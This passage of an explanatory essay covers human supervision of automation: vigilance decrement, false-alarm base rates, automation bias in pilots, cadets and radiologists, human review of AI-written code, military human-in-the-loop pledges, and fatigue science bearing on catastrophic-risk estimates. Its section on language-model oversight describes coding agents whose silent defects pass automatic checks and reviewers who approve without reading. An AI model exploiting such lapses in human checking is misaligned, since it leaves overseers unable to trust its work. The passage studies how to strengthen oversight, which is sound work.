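She also doubted that operators could judge a computer's decisions. If engineers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no better standard to check it against, and so has "an impossible task". This is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly work out that 8,051 is 83 times 97, but most could check it with a pencil. Supervisors are most useful when the computer's answers are easier to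 check than to find.

### Half an hour of attention

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying in 1943 why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. He built a clock whose single hand moved in small jumps, about one a second, and occasionally made a double jump. Volunteers watched it for up to two hours and had to press a button when they saw a double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour, then declined more slowly. A break after 30 minutes restored it.

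Bainbridge concluded from such results that nobody can watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour. A 10 per cent decline is too small to prove that. But three classic experiments that *The vigilance decrement* compares used about one signal every two minutes. Someone watching for a reactor fault may wait years for the first one, and is probably much worse at noticing it than Mackworth's volunteers were at noticing jumps.

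Bainbridge proposed an automatic alarm, but pointed out that somebody must then notice when the alarm stops working. Alarms for very rare events have another problem, because even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

### One alarm in a thousand

Suppose an alarm catches 90 per cent of real events and wrongly goes off for 1 per cent of harmless ones, and one event in 100,000 is real. Among ten million events, 100 are real, and the alarm catches 90 of them. It also goes off for 1 per cent of the other 9,999,900, which is about 100,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 1,112 is genuine.

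| System | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Share genuine | Real events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 90 | 99,999 | 1 in 1,112 | 10 |
| Catches 99% of real events | 99 | 99,999 | 1 in 1,011 | 1 |
| Goes off for 0.1% of harmless events | 90 | 10,000 | 1 in 112 | 10 |
| A second, independent test must agree | 81 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 | 19 |

An operator who handles 20 of the original alarms in each shift will see a genuine one about once every eleven working weeks. If he dismisses them all without checking, he will be right 99.9 per cent of the time and have much more time for other work. He may not learn from the one he gets wrong, because ignoring a real airflow alarm in a laboratory usually causes no infections. If he investigates only a random third of the alarms, the system catches 30 per cent of real events instead of 90 per cent.

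Operators who deal with false alarms learn to doubt alarms, whether or not that habit suits the job. It is sometimes the right habit, as it was for Petrov in 1983. Network-security analysts work in similar conditions. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes them sorting through large numbers of alerts, most of which are false.

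The table suggests that designers should usually reduce false alarms before trying to catch more real events. Requiring a second test reduces false alarms the most, but it nearly doubles the number of real events the system misses, so it would be a bad choice if a single miss could be catastrophic.

### Following the machine

Operators can also show automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. This leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice. Both terms have broader meanings in human reliability analysis.

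*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. An employer therefore can't fix the boredom of monitoring just by giving the supervisor other work.

People also reject good advice from automated systems, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

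Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

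A little knowledge may therefore make people more trusting than none. But switching is not always a mistake, especially for people who can't do the task. In the practice rounds, the average participant identified 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than chance.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young members of the public with some university education. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

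This is encouraging evidence for military training, but it doesn't prove that training caused the difference, because West Point selects its cadets and they took the test three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time. That probably overstates their distrust. Judging by the number of trials, the figure seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change.

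### A second reader who has seen the answer

The result for doctors is more worrying, because they were doing their own job. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

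| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Equivalent rate of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 75% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 69% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 45% |

The last column applies the idea of dependence from THERP, the early method of human reliability analysis. It shows how often a radiologist would have to copy the machine, judging independently the rest of the time, to produce these results. THERP's "high" dependence corresponds to 50 per cent, so the very experienced radiologists were close to it and the others well above it. The calculation assumes that the radiologists would have scored about 80 per cent without any suggestion. If they would have scored only 60 per cent, the top and bottom figures fall to 67 and 24 per cent.

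An analyst who treated an inexperienced radiologist as an independent check would expect the radiologist to miss one in five of the machine's errors. In the experiment, inexperienced radiologists missed four in five. The imaginary product was wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, but radiologists might find a better product's rare errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

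AI advice can still improve medical decisions overall, because most of it may be right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice made a correct decision much more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people managed without AI. The result for wrong advice is the relevant one for judging the doctor as a safeguard, since the safeguard matters only when the machine is wrong.

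### Checking the work of language models

A language model can produce work that looks right but contains a serious mistake. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem.

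Interviews with 12 regular AI users suggest how this habit develops. One said they checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Others kept prompting and approving without reading what they approved, so they would have looked attentive in a log of their activity.

Better displays may not be enough to make supervisors reliable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. They missed small but important errors when they used the usual list of the agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Greater confidence without greater accuracy could make supervisors less reliable if they stop checking sooner.

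People can still catch errors that machines miss. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a scientist worked with a team of AI agents on three experiments. Between 8 and 18 per cent of the corrections came from the scientist catching errors that someone else had introduced. In one case, the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, which led the agents to find a bias in how they were collecting data. These figures include only errors that somebody caught, so the number that everyone missed is unknown.

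### What makes a supervisor better

One simple fix is to have people decide before they see the automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that this makes them rely less on wrong advice. The radiologists, for example, would rate the mammogram before seeing the AI's rating. Explanations from the AI are a less dependable fix. They can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone.

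Training probably helps too. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high for trainee doctors with more radiology training as for those with less. There were only 20 trainees, so the true effect could be much smaller.

There is less direct evidence that accountability helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. But rewarding people for being right doesn't always make them more careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that the effect named in its title persisted even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026)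 recommends a different kind of accountability, in which the person who approves an agent's work doesn't benefit from approving it.

The same paper suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. This danger seems smaller if supervisors know that some errors are planted and learn afterwards which ones.

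Planting errors in a system's output is a way to measure how reliably its supervisor catches them. If she catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her catch rate is 66 to 90 per cent. That is precise enough to distinguish a useful check from a nominal one, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

### Reviewing code at AI companies

According to Infobae (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

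If an engineer's daily code once took a colleague 20 minutes to review, 45 times as much would take 15 hours at the same pace. That doesn't fit in a working day, so the colleague could read faster, read only the riskiest changes or leave most of the reading to another AI. Using another AI might work well, but if it is a copy of the model that wrote the code, it may overlook the same defects.

Evidence from other software projects suggests that reviewing AI's code takes at least as much effort as reviewing a person's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code. It also reports that many AI-written changes get no review, and that people often steer the agent instead of independently checking its code. Decrypt (October 2026) reports that about 88 per cent of code changes at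 Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, but this figure doesn't show how many changes a human checked.

Reviewers also need to know what correct code looks like. Today's engineers learned this by writing it, so they resemble Bainbridge's former manual operators. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees already felt that their own coding skills were "getting rusty". Lack of authority is less of a problem, because an engineer can usually reject a change without much trouble, although someone whose manager rewards output has a reason to approve it.

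Most bugs are harmless or show up quickly. The dangerous ones are silent defects in the code that trains, tests or monitors a model. In 2019, for example, a reversed sign caused an OpenAI model to be trained towards the opposite of its intended goal. A company with limited reviewing time should focus on training, testing and monitoring code, and should insert deliberate errors in that code to test whether reviewers catch them.

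### Humans "involved" in military decisions

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI ("super intelligence") is the Trump administration's term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Unlike the first version, this might not cover a drone's choice of target.

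Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Voice of America (November 2026) reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The human supervisor is therefore only "named" on the four-level scale.

A person can be involved in a decision without having time to think about it. Kahn and colleagues report that American forces used an AI system called Maven extensively in the war against Iran, and that commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. When Maven was used earlier, 20 people matched a targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000. If both groups handled the same number of targets, each target received about a hundredth of the human attention it had before. Some of the lost work was surely clerical, but some may have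 been cross-checking that would reveal a wrong target.

An officer also needs information that doesn't come from the system she is checking. If her map, her list of targets and her estimate of civilian casualties all come from the same software, she can confirm only that they agree with each other. She also needs to know when the system is reliable, because human judgement under stress may be worse than the machine's, as *Vincennes* showed. In the experiment, cadets switched their answers almost twice as often when they learned that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

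Authority may be the hardest of the three to secure. Kahn and colleagues point out that when standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the result can be just as bad as if individuals were biased. An officer who must justify refusals but not approvals will probably approve almost everything.

Even a vague understanding has some value. A rule that a person must approve a major attack prevents two automated systems from escalating a conflict by themselves, and it makes somebody responsible. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries had also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. If there is time, a commander who can ask the other side about a strange signal has a source of information besides her own software.

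## Would biological data about people improve estimates of catastrophic risk?

A commander judging a strange signal may have been awake for twenty hours, have a fever, or be taking a painkiller that makes her drowsy. Barrett and colleagues' nuclear model leaves out such biological facts. Fouchier's and Klotz's estimates of laboratory escapes include only one, the workers' resistance to the virus. Sleep researchers have measured some of the effects of conditions like the commander's in detail, and airlines already use the results to plan crews' working hours.

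The relevant biological data cover sleep, the body clock, stress, illness, medication, age and inherited differences. An employer can respond to poor sleep or a fever by changing the roster or sending the person home. Data about age and genes are useful mainly for deciding who gets the job, because an employer cannot change either, and this use raises harder questions of fairness.

### What the error models already include

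Human reliability analysis has long accounted for bodily conditions, mostly with small multipliers. The table lists HEART's multipliers for these conditions alongside two of its largest, with the changes that Bell and Williams proposed in 2016.

| Condition | Original maximum | Revised maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with a rare but important situation | 17 | 17 |
| Shortage of time | 11 | 11 |
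| Time of day (3 a.m. compared with 4 p.m.) | not included | 2.4 |
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Disrupted sleep, for each 24 hours of sleep lost | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Ill health | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Age, for each ten years from 25 to 85 | 1.02 | 1.16 |

The age factor applies only to tasks of recall, recognition and detection. For example, a 55-year-old might be watching for a warning light at 3 a.m., after a night without sleep and under severe stress. Compared with a calm, rested 25-year-old at 4 p.m., his combined factor is 1.16³ × 1.2 × 2.4 × 2, or about 9. This is still less than HEART's factor for a severe shortage of time.

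The factor for sleep may be too low for some jobs because of how Bell and Williams chose their evidence. They accepted only studies that counted errors, which is sensible for a method that estimates errors, but this excluded a great deal of fatigue research that measures reaction time. They also found few studies on stress, and these gave factors from 1.02 to 2.2.

SPAR-H, the simpler method that the American nuclear regulator uses, combines fatigue, sickness, drugs and personal problems in a single rating called "fitness for duty". Degraded fitness multiplies the probability of error by 5, and a rating of "unfit" sets it to 1. Having barely enough time multiplies it by 10. According to *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, the method's main documents don't clearly explain where its multipliers came from.

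SPAR-H and HEART both rank time pressure above the operator's physical condition. But an analyst who thinks an operator is ill would multiply the estimated probability of error by 5 with SPAR-H and by at most 1.2 with HEART. This fourfold difference matters because a larger effect on each person also makes it much more likely that several people will fail together.

### Tired and drunk

*Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (Dawson and Reid, 1997), a short paper in *Nature*, expressed fatigue as an equivalent amount of alcohol. It concluded that moderate fatigue impairs performance more than the legally prohibited level of alcohol does. A later study for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau tested 39 transport and army employees during 28 hours without sleep and also after measured doses of alcohol. On most tests, people who had been awake for 17 to 19 hours (11 p.m. to 1 a.m. for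 someone who gets up at 6 a.m.) performed as badly as they did with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05 per cent.

The comparison with alcohol is rough. The Australian researchers predicted that people would reach the equivalent of a 0.10 per cent blood alcohol level after 18 to 20 hours awake, while another laboratory put it at 20 to 25 hours, depending on the test. Falleti, Maruff and colleagues (2003), in *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness*, objected that earlier studies had used an unsuitable statistic and had not dealt properly with practice, which improves people's scores and can hide some of the impairment. The body clock also complicates the result, because volunteers who have been awake since morning reach their seventeenth hour late in the evening.

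Most people who work while tired have slept a bit too little for weeks rather than stayed up all night. In a 2003 experiment by Hans Van Dongen's group at the University of Pennsylvania, healthy adults spent 4, 6 or 8 hours a night in bed for two weeks, while others went three nights without sleep. The main measure was the psychomotor vigilance test, in which a person presses a button as soon as a signal appears. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse.

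Lapses increased day after day in the groups that slept 4 or 6 hours. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* points out that after two weeks, the six-hour group had reached the level of one sleepless night on vigilance, and only the four-hour group had reached the level of two. People often mix up the two groups and quote the study as showing that six-hour nights are as bad as two nights without sleep.

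In all the groups, lapses rose almost in a straight line with the total time a person had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. Totals calculated this way support Soon's reading. Six hours in bed a night leaves 18 hours awake, which is 2.16 hours too many and adds up to 30 hours over two weeks, compared with 24 hours for one missed night. Four hours in bed a night adds up to 58 hours over two weeks, compared with 48 hours for two missed nights.

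The volunteers felt sleepier for the first few days, then rated their sleepiness about the same while their lapses kept increasing. An employer who relies on staff to say when they are too tired will therefore miss much of the problem, even if everyone is honest.

Other laboratories have found similar effects. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) covered 66 volunteers who spent 3, 5, 7 or 9 hours a night in bed for a week, and lapses in the three-hour group rose steadily throughout. *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions during 45 days* (Flynn-Evans, Kirkley and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with NASA that confined 20 astronaut-like volunteers to a mock spacecraft, with five hours for sleep on weekdays and eight at weekends. Their average reaction times got worse over the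 mission, but their own ratings of fatigue showed no such trend. Lapses didn't increase significantly either, possibly because some of the crew had arrived short of sleep.

### Two processes

Most models of fatigue descend from the two-process model of sleep, which the Swiss researcher Alexander Borbély developed in the early 1980s. Borbély (2022), in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, traces it back to experiments on animals. Process S is a pressure to sleep that builds up while a person is awake and falls during sleep. Process C is the body clock's effect on sleepiness, which rises and falls over about 24 hours regardless of how much the person has slept. Someone who stays up all night often feels a little better by mid-morning because the body clock has begun to promote wakefulness, even though process S has kept rising.

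On a scale from 0 to 1, and starting from a level S₀, sleep pressure after t hours is

awake: S = 1 − (1 − S₀)e^(−t/18.2)

asleep: S = S₀e^(−t/4.2)

The 18.2 and 4.2 hours are time constants, which set the speed of each process. After 4.2 hours of sleep, about 37 per cent of the pressure remains. A person who sleeps eight hours every night wakes with a sleep pressure of 0.09 and goes to bed at 0.62, compared with 0.17 and 0.69 for someone who sleeps six hours.

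In these equations, sleep pressure settles at a new level within two or three days after a person switches from eight hours of sleep to six, but the volunteers in Pennsylvania got worse for two weeks. Brain recordings during sleep are consistent with the equations. *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* found little evidence that the drive to sleep builds up over repeated weeks of short nights, at least in young adults. Something else must accumulate, so newer fatigue models include slower processes.

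Experiments have contradicted other parts of the original model. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026), a review of forty years of human data, reports that the clock's push to stay awake peaks in the evening, not in the afternoon as the model assumed. The two processes also influence each other continuously instead of simply adding up. Some estimates of the time constant for recovery are about half the original 4.2 hours, which would make the last hour or two of sleep matter less than the model implies. Dijk still thinks the core of the model is valuable.

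### From the laboratory to the roster

Airlines, railways and armed forces use fatigue models to compare work schedules. A planner enters the hours of work and sleep, and the software predicts how alert a typical person would be at each moment. One widely used model, SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness), also accounts for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

The best tests compare the predictions with accidents. Hursh, Raslear and colleagues did this for American freight railways in *Validation and Calibration of a Fatigue Assessment Tool for Railroad Work Schedules*. *The Sleep of Shift Workers in a Remote Mining Operation* reports that a validation of SAFTE on 1,400 rail accidents found a link between predicted alertness and the risk of accidents due to human factors.

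A report for the US Federal Railroad Administration sets a stricter standard for another model, FAID. The model's fatigue scores should be related to accidents caused by people but not to accidents with other causes, such as a broken rail. The report's database had 732 accidents of the first kind and 1,944 of the second. If crews with higher fatigue scores also had more accidents caused by broken rails, the scores would probably be reflecting something else about night work, such as older track or heavier trains.

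Many other validations compare a model with people's ratings of their own tiredness, which are easier to collect but less convincing. *Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores* compares SAFTE's output with ratings from 216 Brazilian aircrew. The review *Sleep, time, and space* describes a test of a British model, SAFE, with data on 324 pilots. SAFE's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the pilots' ratings of their own fatigue, but only 0.57 with their reaction times. Squaring these correlations shows that the model accounts for 72 per cent of the variation in the ratings and 32 per cent of the variation in reaction times, so a regulator who looked only at the ratings would think the model much better than it is.

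Models predict one person's performance much less accurately than a group's average. Flynn-Evans and colleagues ran four models on the mock spacecraft's schedule, and all four reproduced the crew's average lapses reasonably well from day to day. For individuals, the correlations between predicted and actual lapses were between 0.10 and 0.18, so even the best model accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation. The most resilient third of the crew did not do significantly worse, in statistical terms, after five hours in bed than after eight. Flynn-Evans and colleagues concluded that crews could use the models to design schedules but shouldn't use them to decide whether a particular astronaut is fit for duty.

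### Who copes and who doesn't

Some people cope with lost sleep far better than others. In *Classifying attentional vulnerability to total sleep deprivation using baseline features*, 160 young adults stayed up all night. The worst quarter averaged at least 30.6 lapses per test and the best quarter at most 13.6.

To find out whether these differences last, Van Dongen (2004) and three colleagues kept 21 healthy adults awake for 36 hours on three occasions at least two weeks apart. They controlled how long the volunteers spent in bed during the week before each test, so that a few late nights at home couldn't explain the results. They then calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that comes from stable differences between people:

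ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within each person)

The stable share was 286/(286 + 138), or about 67 per cent, for vigilance lapses and as high as 92 per cent on other tests. Dennis, Wohl and colleagues (2017), in *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss*, repeated such tests after gaps averaging more than a year and sometimes exceeding five. They found a stable share of 82 to 95 per cent for total sleep loss and 72 to 92 per cent for shortened nights.

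Suppose an employer therefore gives staff the vigilance test once and bars the worst-scoring quarter from night shifts, to protect those who seem vulnerable. If stable differences between people account for 67 per cent of the variation in scores, and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, only about 58 per cent of the barred staff would score in the worst quarter again on a second test. The other 42 per cent would lose their night shifts partly because of one bad night. Repeating the test would help, but staff would have to go another night without sleep each time.

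The choice of test would also matter. Van Dongen found that the people with the most lapses were not necessarily the worst at mental arithmetic or the ones who felt sleepiest. Vigilance scores might help a firm select good guards but could be a poor way to choose the officer who interprets an ambiguous warning.

Twin studies suggest that genes partly determine how vulnerable people are to sleep loss. *Genetic Markers of Differential Vulnerability to Sleep Loss in Adults* reports that differences between pairs accounted for 56.2 per cent of the variation in vigilance among identical twins, but only 14.5 per cent among fraternal twins. Identical twins share a home as well as their genes, so 56 per cent is about the most that genes could explain in that sample. According to the same review, nobody has yet found a definitive predictor of this vulnerability. *PER3 Polymorphism Predicts Cumulative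 Sleep Homeostatic but Not Neurobehavioral Changes* reports that one well-known candidate, a variant of the body-clock gene *PER3*, did not predict performance when people slept too little for several nights.

Genetic screening could easily become discrimination. *Polygenic risk for schizophrenia is associated with psychomotor vigilance performance impairment*, published in June 2026, found that healthy women with more of the gene variants linked to schizophrenia did worse on a vigilance test when they were short of sleep. The sample was small. An employer who acted on the result would reject healthy women because of a weak statistical link to an illness most of them will never have. American law already bars most employers from using genetic information in hiring, and the science gives them little reason to want an exception.

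### Watching the body at work

Monitoring avoids some of these problems because it measures a person's current condition instead of predicting it from a schedule or a gene. A wristband can estimate how long someone slept, cameras can record how often their eyes close, and electrodes can detect changes in their heartbeat or brain waves. The review *Fatigue Monitoring Through Wearables* explains that monitoring is attractive because models built on group data can't allow for one person's need for sleep, body clock or response to fatigue, and usually ignore the task the person is doing.

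A fatigue monitor has to be calibrated to the person wearing it. *Individual differences in physiologic measures are stable across repeated exposures* found that eye closures, heart rate and one kind of brain wave differed consistently between people who had gone without sleep, and that part of that difference was present before they got tired. A single alarm threshold for everyone would keep flagging some rested people and miss some exhausted ones.

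Suppose staff are seriously impaired on 50 out of every 1,000 shifts. A monitor detects 80 per cent of these and also flags 10 per cent of the shifts on which people are unimpaired. It will flag 40 impaired workers and 95 unimpaired ones, so if everyone flagged is sent home, about seven in ten of them could have worked safely. If impairment doubles a person's error rate, and a rested colleague always takes over, the monitor reduces the total number of errors by less than 4 per cent. If impairment multiplies the error rate by 5, as in SPAR-H, the reduction is 13 per cent.

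Using the device might still be worthwhile in a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, if the people it flagged spent the day on paperwork. It would not be worthwhile if they lost pay, because workers would then learn to fool the device, as the laboratory technician hid her cough.

Medical records raise the same problem in a more serious form. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner deliberately flew it into a mountain in the French Alps and killed all 150 people on board. A doctor had declared him unfit for work, but he didn't tell the airline, and German doctors had strict duties of confidentiality. If employers could see everyone's medical file, pilots who expected to lose their careers would have a strong reason to avoid doctors, and the airline would know less than before. Guaranteed pay during treatment and a realistic way back to flying would probably lead more pilots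 to disclose illness.

Fatigue models need hardly any private information. A planner can compare two rosters using only the hours of work, without knowing whether any worker snores, takes antidepressants or has a baby who wakes at night.

### Presidents and missile crews

The US Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program screens people who handle or control nuclear weapons. Commanders and medical staff review their health, medication, drinking and behaviour, and can take them off duty at once. The programme does not cover the president, who alone can order the weapons' use. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

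Hering's question isn't absurd. For *Mental Illness in U.S. Presidents Between 1776 and 1974* (2006), the psychiatrists Jonathan Davidson, Kathryn Connor and Marvin Swartz examined biographical material on the 37 presidents who held office up to 1974. They judged that 18 (49 per cent) had met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder at some time in their lives, most commonly depression. In ten presidents the disorder was evident while they were in office, and the psychiatrists thought it had probably impaired the work of most of them.

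Davidson and colleagues assessed presidents they had never met by applying modern diagnostic criteria to letters, memoirs and biographies. Biographers choose what to include and may prefer troubled subjects, while presidents and their doctors have hidden illnesses, so the study could have overestimated or underestimated how common psychiatric disorders were. The 49 per cent rate it reported is also not unusual, since large surveys suggest that nearly half of all Americans have a psychiatric disorder at some point.

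A diagnosis is also weak evidence about how a leader will make a particular decision. Davidson and colleagues counted Abraham Lincoln among the presidents with depression, yet few historians think the country would have been safer under a president without it. A healthy president may also believe a false alarm.

An analyst could still include mental illness in a model of nuclear war. If 27 per cent of presidents (10 out of 37) are ill in office, and illness doubles the chance that a president launches on a false alarm, the average chance rises by 27 per cent. Because the sample of presidents is small, the increase could be anywhere from about 15 to 45 per cent. But Barrett and colleagues only assumed, as a starting point, that the chance of a launch in a crisis was one in two, and data on mental illness would hardly improve that figure.

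Sleep might be more relevant than psychiatric diagnosis. A warning could reach a president at three in the morning, when human reliability is lowest according to HEART. Sleep inertia would be worst during the few minutes available for a decision. A psychiatric examination would not reveal this impairment. The remedy would be a briefing simple enough for a groggy person to follow and a procedure that doesn't depend on that person alone.

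For decades, aviation has screened pilots for medical risks while also preparing for those that screening misses. The Flight Safety Foundation (2012) describes a study of 36 cases in which pilots became incapacitated. Thirteen were cardiovascular, and the risk from heart disease and stroke clearly increased with age, which supports medical screening of older pilots. But one pilot had a stroke at 33, and two others became incapacitated at 24, one from a perforated appendix and the other from epilepsy. Airliners carry a second pilot because screening can't catch every case.

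A rule that a second official must agree to a launch would similarly protect against a president who was ill, drunk, half asleep or mistaken, without anyone having to diagnose which. It would be less intrusive than a medical board that could suspend an elected president, and the president's opponents would be eager to influence such a board. The Constitution allows the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet to remove an incapacitated president's powers, but they could not do so in the time it takes a missile to arrive. However, requiring a second official's agreement might make it easier for an enemy to delay or prevent a justified response.

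### A 350-fold range and a night shift

Better biological data about people would do little to narrow estimates of catastrophic risk. Barrett and colleagues' 90 per cent range for the yearly probability of inadvertent nuclear war spans a factor of 350. Suppose one human error rate in the model is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If sleep researchers measured it perfectly, and the uncertainties are independent and multiply together, the range would narrow from 350-fold to about 300-fold, which is too little to change anyone's choice of policy.

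A laboratory could easily use the same knowledge to change its roster. If Kim and colleagues' experienced volunteers made their 4 errors per 1,000 manipulations at the best time of day, and HEART's factor of 2.4 is right, their rate at 3 a.m. would be 9.6 per 1,000. The share of laboratory plates with at least one error would rise from 32 to 60 per cent. A laboratory could avoid this increase by doing its most dangerous work in the afternoon, without knowing the probability of a pandemic or anything about its employees' health.

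For catastrophic risk, however, the strongest reason to collect biological data is the dependence between people's failures. THERP's rule covers cases in which one person's failure makes the next more likely. Tiredness can also make several people more likely to fail at the same time, even if they never speak to each other.

Suppose each person who checks a piece of work normally misses a fault 1 per cent of the time. On one night in ten the whole team is exhausted, and SPAR-H's factor of 5 raises that rate to 5 per cent. Each person's average is then 1.4 per cent. An analyst who knows only the average will estimate the chance that every checker misses the fault by multiplying together one 1.4 per cent for each checker.

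| Number of checkers | All miss the fault, calculated from the average | All miss it, if they are tired on the same nights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 71 | 1 in 71 |
| 2 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 364,000 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 26 million | 1 in 1.6 million |

The average failure rate is enough to estimate the risk with a single checker, but with four checkers it understates the risk by a factor of 16. With three checkers, 93 per cent of the cases in which all of them fail happen on the bad nights. Systems that guard against catastrophes usually have several layers, so a model without biological data will be least accurate for these systems.

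All of this depends on how much lost sleep raises the chance of error. With HEART's factor of 1.2 for a lost night instead of SPAR-H's 5, the estimate for three checkers would be only 1 per cent too low, and the analyst could ignore the problem. The vigilance experiments suggest that 5 is more realistic for someone who has to notice a rare signal, although 1.2 may be closer for someone following a written procedure in daylight. Flynn-Evans and colleagues warn that the vigilance test is especially sensitive to lost sleep and may not reflect performance on more complex tasks.

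The middle column of the table also shows the risk if a manager arranged for the three checkers to be tired independently of each other, rather than all on the same nights. The risk would fall to about a fifth of its previous level, even though nobody would sleep more. Many airlines similarly have their two pilots eat different meals, so that one contaminated meal can't disable both.

Epidemics create this kind of dependence on a larger scale, because they make some staff ill and the rest have to work longer hours. During COVID-19, some international flights were exempt from the usual limits on crews' duty hours, and *Flight crew fatigue risk assessment for international flights* used the SAFE model to assess the resulting fatigue. A laboratory studying the virus behind an outbreak could be short of healthy, rested people just when it had the most dangerous samples to handle.

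A nuclear crisis would tire the operators, generals and leaders on both sides. If it lasted thirteen days, like the Cuban missile crisis, and everyone spent six hours a night in bed, they would build up about 28 hours of excess wakefulness, which would impair them roughly as much as a night without sleep. Most of them wouldn't realise how impaired they were. A second official who had sat through every meeting would then be a weaker check than one who had slept. A government could plan for this by dividing its senior advisers into two shifts before a crisis begins, and by making sure that at least one person who has to agree to a launch has slept.
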